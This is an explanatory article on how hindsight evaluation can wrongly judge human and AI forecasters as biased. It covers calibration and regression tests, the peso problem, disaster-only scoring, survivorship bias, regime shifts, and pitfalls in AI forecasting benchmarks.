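# When hindsight evaluation wrongly finds AI forecasters and agents irrational

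## What does it mean to call a forecaster biased?

Hindsight evaluation compares a forecaster's predictions with what later happened. Economists have evaluated professional forecasters this way for more than half a century, and AI developers now do the same with language models that assign probabilities to future events. A forecaster that used its information correctly can still look biased because a rare event failed to occur, the world changed during the evaluation period, or the forecaster was still learning. Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a real defect to bad luck.

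Suppose an AI system gives each of twenty banks a 5% chance of failing within a year, and none fails. An evaluator looks back at twenty warnings and no failures, and calls the system alarmist.

If each of the twenty banks had a 5% chance of failing, and failures were independent, the chance of a year with no failures was 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each had a 1% chance, it was about 82%. The record therefore favours the evaluator's view by a little over two to one, which is weak evidence. "Alarmist" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the numbers were too high this time, that the system started with a wrong idea of how often banks fail, or that it mishandled the news about these banks.

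### Errors, scores and Bayes' rule

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast has an error of +0.3 or −0.7. Each bank forecast has an error of −0.05.

A single error is almost no evidence of whether a probability was right, so evaluators pool forecasts. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of 100 events with a forecast of 0.7, about 70 of which should occur. To compute a common summary, the expected calibration error, evaluators sort forecasts into bins by stated probability and average the gap between each bin's mean forecast and the share of its events that happened. The bank forecasts all fall in one bin, with a gap of 0.05.

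The Brier score is the squared gap between probability and outcome, averaged over questions, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The bank record scores 0.0025, which is very good. If one bank had failed, as the forecasts implied, the score would have been 0.0475, nineteen times as high, so the evaluator is criticising a system that scored better than expected.

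A prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster holds before seeing the evidence in question. Bayes' rule says how to revise it:

P(event | evidence) = P(evidence | event) × P(event) / P(evidence)

Bossaerts (1998), in *The Dynamics Of Equity Prices In Fallible Markets*, gives a small example. A contract pays a dollar in one state and nothing in the other, and the market's prior for the paying state is 1/4. Good news arrives with probability 1/2 if the contract is going to pay and 1/3 if it is not. Anyone with that prior and those likelihoods must raise the probability of the paying state to 1/3 if good news arrives and lower it to 1/5 if it doesn't.

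### Three claims in one word

In its mildest sense, "biased" means that the forecasts missed. This is an ex post judgement, made after the outcomes are known, and it doesn't explain why the forecasts missed. The statistical definition is close to this sense. *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Mincer and Zarnowitz, 1969) defines bias as the expected outcome minus the expected forecast.

A stronger claim is that the forecaster started with a mistaken prior or a mistaken model of how the world produces outcomes. A still stronger claim is that it updated wrongly, for instance by counting the same news twice or ignoring it. Only faulty updating is irrational in the strict sense that Bossaerts defends, which treats rationality as a property of learning rather than of beliefs.

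Some economists use "biased" more broadly. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, adopt the economist Thomas Sargent's definition, on which expectations are rational when outcomes do not differ from them in any regular or predictable way. To meet that standard, a forecaster usually needs to know the true process that generates outcomes, in addition to following Bayes' rule. This stronger assumption is called rational expectations. The weaker requirement, that a forecaster use Bayes' rule to revise whatever prior it had, is called rational updating.

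With Bossaerts's contract, a forecaster can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still give probabilities that are too high. Suppose the forecaster's prior is still 1/4, but the paying state actually occurs one time in ten. After good news, the forecaster gives a probability of 33%, but the contract pays 14% of the time. Without good news, it gives 20%, but the contract pays 8% of the time.

### The standard tests

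The simplest test is whether the average forecast error differs from zero by more than chance would allow. A negative average means the forecasts were too high on average. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, applied this test to three models now well behind the frontier (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), using 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The mean errors were −0.118, −0.071 and −0.140, respectively, with signs reversed to match the definition above because Spiro subtracts the outcome from the forecast. Spiro concludes that all three models "systematically" overestimated the chance of Yes. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for Metaculus's human community.

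If the questions were independent, luck is a poor explanation for those averages, since even the smallest is about four standard errors from zero. The agreement between the models adds less evidence than it seems to, because errors on the same question share the same outcome. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have errors correlated at exactly 1, so the average correlation of 0.77 that Spiro takes as a sign of shared failings could partly reflect the shared outcomes.

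Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed a fuller test, a regression of outcomes on forecasts:

outcome = a + b × forecast + residual

For a forecaster with nothing to correct, a is 0 and b is 1. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts were too extreme. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.5, for example, events forecast at 90% happen 70% of the time and events forecast at 10% happen 30% of the time. A slope above 1 means that the forecasts were too timid. The same regression splits the mean squared error into parts:

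mean squared error = (mean error)² + (1 − b)² × variance of forecasts + (1 − r²) × variance of outcomes

Here r² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the regression accounts for. The last term is the error that remains after the best straight-line correction. Mincer and Zarnowitz used the split on business forecasts of the American economy from 1953 to 1963. In one set of consumer-spending forecasts, with eleven observations, 76% of the squared error came from the mean error, because the forecasters kept guessing too low. The Brier score is itself a mean squared error, so the split applies to it too. For the twenty banks, the whole 0.0025 is mean error, so the split counts all of it as bias even though the score is excellent.

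An equivalent version regresses the error on the forecast and tests whether the slope is zero. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) applied it to AI agents forecasting prices in an experimental market, and counted the agents whose slope did not differ significantly from zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, while most agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o made errors that were predictable from their forecasts. This count favors agents with noisy records, because a noisy slope is rarely significant.

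A later test looks at how forecasts move. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regress the error on the latest revision:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + residual

A forecaster has access to its own revision. If the revision helped predict the coming error, the forecaster should already have used it, so the slope should be zero. Economists read a positive slope as under-reaction and a negative slope as over-reaction. For example, if a forecaster moves from 40% to 50% and a is zero, a slope of +0.5 means that on average it should have moved to 55%, and a slope of −0.5 means that on average it should have stopped at 45%.

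That reading is safe only when the revision belongs to a single forecaster. Broer and Kohlhas (2024), in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, ran the test on half a century of US inflation forecasts from one survey of professionals. The slope was +1.118 for the average forecast and −0.199 for individuals, so the same people seem to under-react as a group but over-react individually. The group result need not involve any irrationality. Each forecaster has some private information and sensibly discounts it because it is noisy. Averaging the forecasts cancels the noise but not the discounting, so the average moves less than the pooled information would justify, but no forecaster had all of that information. Coibion and Gorodnichenko therefore treat a positive slope in average forecasts as a measure of how slowly information spreads. The negative slope for individuals is much harder to explain this way.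 An AI ensemble that averages several models, each with different search results, could show the same harmless positive slope.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran the individual version on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. The model saw forty values from an artificial series, in which a fixed share of each value carries over to the next, and then forecast the next two values, round after round. The slopes ranged from −0.456 when nothing carried over to −0.260 when everything did. Gao and colleagues interpreted this as over-reaction and retrained the model on forecasts computed from the true process, which brought the slopes close to zero. The finding may not extend to stronger models. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) put questions from the same family of experiments to several models and found that the advanced large models made "largely rational"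 forecasts, which implied a carry-over close to the real one.

The forecaster with the mistaken prior about the contract would fail all of these tests. Over a long record, its mean error would be −0.15, regressing outcomes on its forecasts would give a slope of 0.49, and regressing its errors on its revisions would give a slope of −0.51. An evaluator would report that it over-reacted more strongly than Qwen, even though it updated perfectly.

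### What the tests take for granted

All of these tests treat the record as a representative sample of what could have happened. A rare event that a forecaster rightly allowed for may not occur in the record, which economists call the peso problem. The choice of questions can also distort the sample. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of questions resolved by January 2024 that included questions of the type "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Such a question can resolve that early only if the answer is yes. A forecaster who gave sensible low probabilities to a hundred questions of this type would be scored only on those where the event happened.

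The tests also need a stable process. Mincer and Zarnowitz say that adding the average past error to future forecasts helps only if the process behind the series "remains basically unchanged". According to Bossaerts, outcomes are a good guide to what people should have expected if the world is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not drift, and ergodic, meaning that over one long history each possibility occurs about as often as its probability implies. These are strong assumptions to make about an economy or AI progress. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, a newsletter post by a co-author of the economist Roman Frydman, concludes that they do not.

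The forecaster must also have been able to know, when making the forecast, whatever the test detects. A regression fitted to the whole record uses outcomes that came after most of the forecasts. Eva and Winkler object that the forecaster never had a slope estimated this way. The Qwen experiment has a milder version of this problem, because the benchmark came from the true process and the model had only the numbers it was given.

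If all these conditions hold, a failed test counts against rational expectations, but it doesn't show whether the prior or the updating was at fault.

### Why the distinction matters for AI systems

AI forecasters are now good enough for people to act on. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best systems had likely matched elite human forecasters, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found professionals ahead, but not by a significant margin. But these systems have short track records. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, ranks a system provisionally once 225 of its questions have resolved, typically about ten days after submission, and fully after 50 days. Those 225 questions all resolve within the same few days, so one market fall can decide dozens of them. A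 proper live test can take months or years, as Paleka and colleagues point out, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

The right repair for a system depends on which kind of bias it has. A system that was only unlucky needs none. A wrong starting frequency calls for recalibration, a fixed adjustment to the stated probabilities. Faulty updating may call for retraining, which is risky when nobody knows the true process. In a second exercise, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen to forecast monthly stock returns. Because expected returns can't be observed, they used the actual returns that followed in 2001–2011 as the right answers. Before training, the model tended to project last month's return forward. Afterwards it tended slightly to predict reversals, and it still did so on data from 2016 to 2024. Training of this kind teaches the model the patterns of one period, including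 those that arose by chance.

The evaluator of the twenty bank forecasts might recalibrate the system to forecast 0% instead of 5%. If 5% was right, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.0475 to 0.05, a difference too small to show on most leaderboards. A bank regulator relying on the new figure would stop preparing for a failure that should happen about once a year.

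## How can a forecaster who is right about a rare event look wrong for years?

The peso problem takes its name from Mexico, whose government held the peso at 12.5 to the US dollar, or 8 cents, from 1954 until 1976. Forward and futures contracts let traders agree on a price for pesos that would change hands months later. In the years before 1976, those prices stayed below 8 cents. As forecasts of the exchange rate, they were too low month after month because the peso didn't fall. On 31 August 1976, the government let the currency float, and within weeks a dollar bought about 20 pesos.

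Kenneth Rogoff wrote about the case in an unpublished manuscript in 1977, and William Krasker used the phrase "peso problem" in the title of a 1980 paper. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that asset prices depend on unlikely outcomes as well as likely ones, and that an extreme but unlikely outcome can make markets "look flawed, even if they are not".

Suppose traders knew that each month the peso had a 5% chance of dropping from 8 cents to 5. Ignoring any extra payment for risk, the right price for next month's peso was 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 5 = 7.85 cents. In a quiet month the forecast error is +0.15 cents. In the month of the devaluation it is −2.85 cents. Weighted by their probabilities, these cancel exactly:

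0.95 × 0.15 − 0.05 × 2.85 = 0

So the expected error is zero over all the histories that could have happened, but +0.15 cents every month over those that stop before the devaluation.

The same holds for any yes-or-no event. A forecaster who correctly says p has an error of 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p, which averages to zero. But if we look only at histories in which the event doesn't happen, every error is −p. If the risk is 1% a month, five years pass without the event 55% of the time, and in those cases a forecaster who is exactly right about the risk errs in the same direction every month.

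### What a quiet record does to the tests

A significance test usually doesn't protect the forecaster, even though it should account for the short record and the rarity of the event. Suppose the forecaster correctly gives 3% in ten months and 7% in ten others, and nothing happens. The mean error is −5 percentage points. An evaluator who estimates the standard error from the spread of the errors gets about 0.46 points, and reports a bias eleven standard errors from zero. That estimate is too small because, when the event never occurs, the errors vary only as much as the forecasts do. The true standard error, which allows for the chance of the event, is about 4.9 points, so the mean error is roughly one standard error from zero. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression of outcomes on forecasts is also misleading. Every outcome is 0, so the slope is 0, and the forecasts appear to contain no information.

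Resampling can't supply the missing event either. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, scored six Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They bootstrapped confidence intervals by redrawing the questions at random 10,000 times. This is reasonable for their full set, where both answers were common, but if a record contained no crashes, none of the redrawn records would contain one.

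Li and colleagues compare each model with a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved yes. This is a sensible way to avoid crediting a model with skill when it scores well only because most questions resolved the same way. But nobody knows the share of yes resolutions until afterwards. If no questions resolved yes, the constant forecast is 0% and gets a perfect score of 0, so a forecaster who said 5% scores worse even if 5% was the correct probability.

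Rankings can be wrong for the same reason. In the year when none of the twenty banks failed, a rival who said 0% for all of them would have beaten the system that said 5%. If one bank had failed, the system would have won, scoring 0.0475 to the rival's 0.05 (lower is better). Always saying 0% beats correctly saying p whenever the event's frequency in the record is below p/2. At 5%, the less accurate forecaster wins about 36% of the time with twenty independent questions and about 3% of the time with 225. That improvement depends heavily on independence. If all 225 questions depend on one market crash with a 5% chance, the forecaster who ignored crashes wins 95% of the time.

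### Looking only at the disasters

The opposite error is to conclude that a forecaster was wrong because an unlikely event happened. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 2% chance to each of 100 independent disasters. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. When one does, somebody will find the forecast and ask how an expert could have said 2%.

If two of the hundred events happen, the forecaster's Brier score on those two is 0.96. A rival who said 50% to everything scores 0.25 on them and seems to have foreseen them better. Over all hundred questions, the forecaster scores 0.0196 and the rival scores 0.25.

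In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain that if forecasters are evaluated only after a catastrophe has occurred, they do best by always predicting one. One of their examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Three years later, the supreme court cleared the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

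Their simulation shows how far the practice can mislead. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and noise, with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution and always forecasts its average, zero. The "extremist" knows everything the perfect forecaster does but adds 2.5 to every forecast. These are the mean squared errors over 10,000 draws:

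| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist does ten times worse than the perfect forecaster overall, but does best of the three on the extreme events that make the news. This reversal depends on weak predictability. When the predictable part of the outcome is large relative to the noise, the perfect forecaster also does best on the extremes. The dilemma is therefore worst in fields like seismology and macroeconomics, where outcomes are hard to predict.

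The reason has to do with what makes a score honest. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper. Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome destroys this property. A forecaster whose true distribution is g now does best by reporting

f(y) = w(y) g(y) / ∫ w(z) g(z) dz

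Suppose a yes-or-no event has true probability q, and the evaluator gives an event w times as much attention as a non-event. The best report is then wq / (wq + 1 − q). If q = 2% and w = 50, the best report is 51%. If the evaluator looks only at events, it is 100%.

An evaluator can safely select cases by the forecast. For example, they can take every occasion on which a system gave a bank at least a 20% chance of failing, and check whether the share that failed roughly matches the forecasts. Selecting only the banks that failed, and then checking the probability the system had given each one, rewards extreme forecasts.

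Real forecasts show the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that forecast best over the whole period let both its coefficients and its volatility change over time. On roughly the worst tenth of quarters for growth, a much simpler model did better. On high-inflation quarters, all four models seemed better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

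Favoring forecasters because they predicted the last disaster may even lead people to choose worse forecasters. Lerch and colleagues cite work by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang on a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists, in which those who predicted extreme outcomes more accurately tended to be less accurate overall.

### Weighted scores, and where they fail

People who care mostly about disasters still have a legitimate reason to want a score that emphasises them. Lerch and colleagues examine several that remain proper. The easiest to follow builds on the Brier score. For a quantity such as next quarter's growth, take the forecast probability F(z) that the outcome y will be at or below some threshold z, and compute the Brier score for that event. Then add up the scores over all thresholds, giving more weight to those that matter:

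weighted score = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was at or below z and 0 otherwise. The weight depends on the threshold z, which the evaluator fixes in advance, so a forecaster who predicted calamity is still penalized each time none comes. With all the weight on the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist in the simulation falls back to last place, scoring 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. The unconditional forecaster scores 0.019, so the weighted score barely distinguishes it from the perfect forecaster.

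It also does not solve the peso problem. If no observation falls in the region of interest, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put there, and the forecaster who put less scores better. In one of the simulations, with 100 observations from a distribution prone to extremes, moving the threshold further out made the tests more likely to favour the forecast that understated the extremes. Lerch and colleagues conclude that weighted scores add little statistical power, and that arguably the only remedy is to evaluate all available cases.

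*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) makes a narrower case for the weighted scores. A forecast can be good in the region that a user cares about and poor elsewhere, and an ordinary score may then lead the user to reject it for faults that don't matter to them. That seems right, as long as the region contains some observations. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious fix for forecasts that consist of a single number, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers scores for these forecasts that emphasise extremes while still comparing forecasters over the same full set of events.

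### Markets that did not survive

The disaster in the peso case eventually appeared in the data, but sometimes a disaster removes the affected cases from the data. Suppose a stock market has a 2% chance each year of losing everything and returns 7% in every other year. Its expected return is 0.98 × 1.07 − 1, or about 4.9%. Over fifty years, 36% of such markets survive, and a historian who studies only the survivors measures a return of 7%. Investors who correctly expected 4.9% then look too pessimistic by about two points a year. Adding more surviving markets to the sample doesn't correct the error, since none of them had the disaster.

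*Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) gives a more general version, in which prices wander randomly around a trend and a market that hits a floor closes for good. As Goetzmann later summarised it in NBER's *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, looking only at surviving markets biases measured returns upward, and the higher the floor, the larger the bias. Brown and colleagues considered this directly relevant to the equity premium puzzle, the finding that stocks have returned more than standard theories of risk can explain. Part of that premium may compensate investors for the risk of disasters that happened in other markets.

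Selection of this kind can also create the appearance of skill. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, 1992) reports that dropping failed mutual funds from the sample can make past performance seem to predict future performance. The effect can be strong enough to match the evidence that researchers had taken as proof of predictability. A risky fund that is still in the data has probably done well in more than one period, because otherwise it would have closed.

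### Which AI question sets are exposed

Short-horizon questions about wars, crashes and outages most closely resemble the peso case. An outage with a 5% chance per quarter has about a 0.6% chance over ten days, roughly the time ForecastBench takes to rank a new system provisionally. Even with 225 independent questions like this, there is a 28% chance that no outage occurs and a system that always forecasts 0% ranks first. Real questions are less independent. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues tabulated, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts.

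The choice of score can make this problem worse. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested language models on an unfolding war, with windows as short as one week, and acknowledges that a different window could change how some events count. It summarises the forecasts by the mean absolute gap between probability and outcome, where lower is better. This score is improper, which means a forecaster can improve its expected score by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. For an event with a true 5% chance, the expected gap is 0.095 for a forecaster who says 5% and 0.05 for one who says 0%. The forecaster who says 0% therefore scores better on average, however long the record. Under the Brier score, it would score better only if the event happened to occur less often than expected.

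The Brier score can rank a forecaster who predicts rare events perfectly below one with no special insight into them. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark with fifty coin-flip questions and fifty rare events that each have a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips scores 0.125. One who has no special insight into the rare events but improves its coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10 and ranks higher, since lower scores are better.

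Question sets built from news reports have the opposite bias, because newspapers seldom report that an unlikely thing failed to happen. Paleka and colleagues quote a generated question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Almost any sensible forecaster would have said nearly 0% beforehand. Paleka's team estimates, by judgement, that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. Survivorship also biases these sets. A company that closes early in 2025 soon drops out of the news, so nobody generates a question about its third-quarter revenue, which would be zero.

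Questions with distant deadlines, like the one about a civil war in Sudan, can also make an accurate forecaster look wrong. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a perfect forecaster on 100,000 events that could happen at any time before their deadlines. At every evaluation date before the last deadline had passed, the forecasts looked too low. On Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 resolved events had deadlines after the date of data collection, but including them raised the measured frequency of yes by 1.47 percentage points. Evaluators can avoid this bias by scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed, even if that means discarding some that have already resolved. Lehmann prefers to have forecasters give a probability for each year, so that evaluators don't have to wait for a distant deadline.

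### How good are language models at low probabilities?

The evidence is limited and mixed. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the models were fairly well calibrated when they gave an event less than a 10% chance, but overconfident when they gave high probabilities.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The model gave 36 events a probability below 10%, with an average of 5.4%. Those forecasts implied that about two of the events would happen, but seven did (19%). If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about three times in a thousand, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. However, all 300 questions resolved within 46 days, so the same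 news may have affected several outcomes, which could account for some of the excess.

Some other results in the same benchmark probably reflect a misunderstanding. Nel asked each model for an answer and for its confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once. If it had expected yes almost every time, it would have been right on about 40% of the questions, the share that resolved yes, but it was right on 65%. It must often have answered no and then stated its confidence in no. If evaluators read 95% confidence in no as a 95% forecast of yes, the model's calibration will look terrible even if its beliefs were well calibrated.

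Results by topic are even more sensitive to a few answers. Li and colleagues had only 34 geopolitics questions after the cutoff they set to keep outcomes out of the Claude models' training data. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on them and its successor Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. Five confidently wrong answers would be enough to make Opus 4.6 look that much worse.

Calibration in the lowest bins can make the better forecaster look worse. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one of the hundred becomes pope. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5% to everyone else has worse calibration, because one in five of the front-runners won rather than one in ten. Yet the second forecast is more useful and has a better Brier score.

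Market prices are an imperfect substitute for the unknown true probabilities of unlikely events. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that on Kalshi and Polymarket, prices for unlikely outcomes tend to be too high when resolution is far off. A model that gives 2% where the market gives 5% might therefore be correcting the market, but a small sample can't show whether it is. For example, *Winning by Peeking* (2026) reports 33 Polymarket contracts priced at about 25%, of which 12% paid out. That gap is only 1.7 standard errors and was the largest shortfall among ten bins, so it may be due to chance. An evaluator would need roughly 250 independent questions to tell a true 2% from a true 5% with conventional error rates.

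## How do sudden changes in the world make sound forecasts look systematically wrong?

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates outcomes, such as a central bank becoming tougher on inflation. Each period between breaks is called a regime. In the peso case, the record lacked the one event that would have shown the traders were right. Breaks can also make sound forecasts look systematically wrong in a record with plenty of events, if too many of those events come from the same regime.

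### Knowing the regime but not when it will end

Suppose that inflation drifts back toward its average after every shock. In a persistent regime, 90% of any gap between inflation and its average carries over to the next quarter. In a calmer regime, only 50% does. The economy is now in the persistent regime and has a 90% chance of still being there next quarter. A forecaster who knows all this should multiply today's gap by

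0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

If inflation is 5 points above average, the forecast for next quarter's gap from average is 4.3 points. If the regime lasts, the gap will average 4.5 points, so the average error is +0.2 points, or +0.04 times the current gap. If the regime ends, the gap will average 2.5 points, so the average error is −1.8 points, or −0.36 times the current gap. The regime is nine times as likely to last as to end, so the expected error is zero.

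While the regime lasts, though, the forecaster moves too little every quarter and seems to under-react to current inflation. When the regime ends, it seems to have over-reacted. An evaluator who regresses the errors on the current gap, using quarters that begin in the persistent regime with gaps of similar size, will get roughly

slope = 0.4 × (0.1 − share of quarters in which the regime ended)

where 0.4 is the difference between the two rates of persistence. The slope is +0.02 if the regime ended in 5% of those quarters and −0.04 if it ended in 20%. It is zero only if the regime ended exactly as often as the forecaster expected.

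An evaluator who had seen only the persistent regime might tell the forecaster to use 0.9 instead of 0.86, which would make the forecasts worse on average. The part of the mean squared error that comes from not knowing the next regime would rise from 0.0144 times the squared gap to 0.016 times, and the forecaster would miss by more when the regime ended.

Hajdini and Kurmann (2024), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, prove the general result for forecasters who know the current regime and the exact odds of every switch. In their main example, the regimes differ in how strongly a variable responds to shocks, but they note that the result also holds when persistence changes. The effects can be much larger than in the inflation example. In one of their simulations, the variable responds four times as strongly in one regime as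 in the other, and each regime has a 70% chance of continuing. Their formula implies that a forecaster in the weak regime will err on average by −0.81 times the current value if the regime continues and by +1.89 times if it switches.

These errors cancel out over a long enough record, because each kind of switch eventually occurs about as often as its probability implies. Hajdini and Kurmann find that, with the values in that simulation, this takes longer than the surveys of economic forecasters have existed.

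### Waves in the inflation surveys

Hajdini and Kurmann looked for this pattern in the average forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They regressed the error in forecasts of inflation over the coming year on the latest forecast revision. For 1970 to 2019, the slope is 1.01 and statistically significant, which economists would normally read as under-reaction. When the sample starts in 1983 instead, the slope is 0.11 and insignificant.

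When the error is regressed on current inflation instead, the slope is close to zero over the whole period but a significant −0.17 from 1983 onward. An evaluator who had only the later data would therefore conclude that the same forecasters over-react to current inflation rather than under-react to news.

Hajdini and Kurmann also estimated both regressions over ten-year windows that moved forward one quarter at a time. In the 1970s, and again from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, inflation forecast errors were positively related to revisions and negatively related to current inflation. Both relationships were weaker in the 1980s and after the mid-2000s.

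Regime changes would produce waves like these. As the window moves, it gains some switches and loses others, so the share of switches in it repeatedly rises above and falls below what forecasters expected. In a simulation without regime changes, the slopes in such windows almost never differed significantly from zero after a small-sample correction, whereas with regime changes they varied widely and were often significant. Explaining why the two slopes have opposite signs requires a richer model, in which the errors depend on several economic variables at once and a regression on any one of them omits the others.

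The survey evidence is less conclusive than the proof. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports a slope of 1.117 (standard error 0.595) for the 1970s and 0.072 (standard error 0.139) for 1980 to 2019. The difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

The regime changes that Hajdini and Kurmann tried also explain little. They estimated a model of the US economy in which the Federal Reserve alternates between responding strongly and weakly to inflation. In slides for an earlier version (Hajdini and Kurmann 2022), they put the chance of staying in the strong regime from one quarter to the next at 97.9%, and in the weak regime at 96.6%. The regimes would therefore last about twelve and seven years on average, so a ten-year window could easily contain no switch. Even so, changes in monetary policy accounted for only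 a small part of the waves in the model, and the model's waves mostly looked different from the survey's. A test based on simulations of the model did not decisively reject rational expectations, but Hajdini and Kurmann say that this is not an endorsement of that assumption. Other regime changes, such as shifts in the long-run trend of inflation, might fit better.

### When nobody can tell whether a change will last

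Hajdini and Kurmann's forecasters always know which regime they are in, but currency traders in the early 1980s did not. From 1980 to 1985, the dollar was on average stronger than forward prices had implied, and market participants' survey forecasts also underestimated it. Some economists concluded that the market was irrational. Lewis (1989), in *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange*, asked how much of the error could have come from traders sensibly working out whether a change in the American economy was permanent.

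The change was a rise in the demand for money around October 1981. The Federal Reserve's operating procedure at the time did not automatically supply enough money to match it, so higher demand would tend to strengthen the dollar. In Lewis's estimates, which allow for changes in interest rates, average growth in real money demand went from about −0.30% a month to +0.36%. Monthly figures are noisy, so a few high ones could have been chance.

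Lewis's traders consider two possible average growth rates, the old one and the new one, and use Bayes' rule to revise the probability of each after seeing more data. Their forecast is the average of the two rates, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose the traders think there is a 10% chance the change is real. They forecast growth of about −0.24%. If the change is real, growth will be 0.60 points higher than that on average, and if it isn't, growth will be 0.07 points lower. Given their beliefs, the expected error is zero. But an evaluator who knows the change was real sees only the positive errors. These shrink as the traders become convinced, but when the traders think the chance is 50%, the average error is still 0.33 points.

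Today's exchange rate also depends on what traders expect to happen later, so the dollar jumps every time they become more confident that money demand has risen permanently. Faster learning shortens the period in which traders mistake a lasting change for noise, but it also makes these jumps bigger, so it doesn't always reduce the average error.

Lewis reconstructed the traders' beliefs by assuming they were 99% or 99.9% sure of the change by July 1984, then applying Bayes' rule backwards through the data. In the 99% version, the probability of the new regime was still about 1% in April 1983. It reached 74% in August, fell to 35% in October and was back at 82% in November, so traders who followed Bayes' rule exactly would have looked indecisive as well as wrong.

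Over the period Lewis studied, the forward market underpredicted the dollar by an average of 0.95% a month against the German mark and 1.08% against the British pound. Learning could account for between 0.42% and 0.77% a month, depending on the final probability and on how strongly expectations affect today's exchange rate. Lewis summarises this as roughly half the error. For this estimate, Lewis deliberately used low values for the effect of expectations, 0.8 and 14 on the model's scale. A value of about 25 would explain the whole error against the mark, and an earlier study had suggested 100.

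The model does much worse at explaining when the errors happened. Lewis's variances and covariances imply that the month-by-month correlation between predicted and actual errors was below 0.1 in all the main versions. Lewis argues that this is not a fair test, since the predicted errors must fade to zero by the end of the period, which pulls the covariance toward zero. Still, the low correlation means that the evidence for learning comes mostly from the average error.

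The main version also gives the traders some benefit of hindsight. They know what the new regime would look like if it came, which Lewis estimated from data running to June 1984. In another version, they start with no information about the new average and learn it as they go. With the lowest value for the effect of expectations, learning then accounts for 0.34% to 0.50% a month, so the result doesn't depend much on hindsight.

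Lewis points out a more serious problem, which is that traders' errors persisted over longer periods, when they should have died out if traders were learning about a single permanent change. Lewis concludes that learning can't be the only explanation, and suggests that traders also expected future policy changes and demanded payment for risk. Payment for risk is unlikely to explain all the remaining errors, because survey forecasts, which include no such payment, generally had even larger errors than forward prices.

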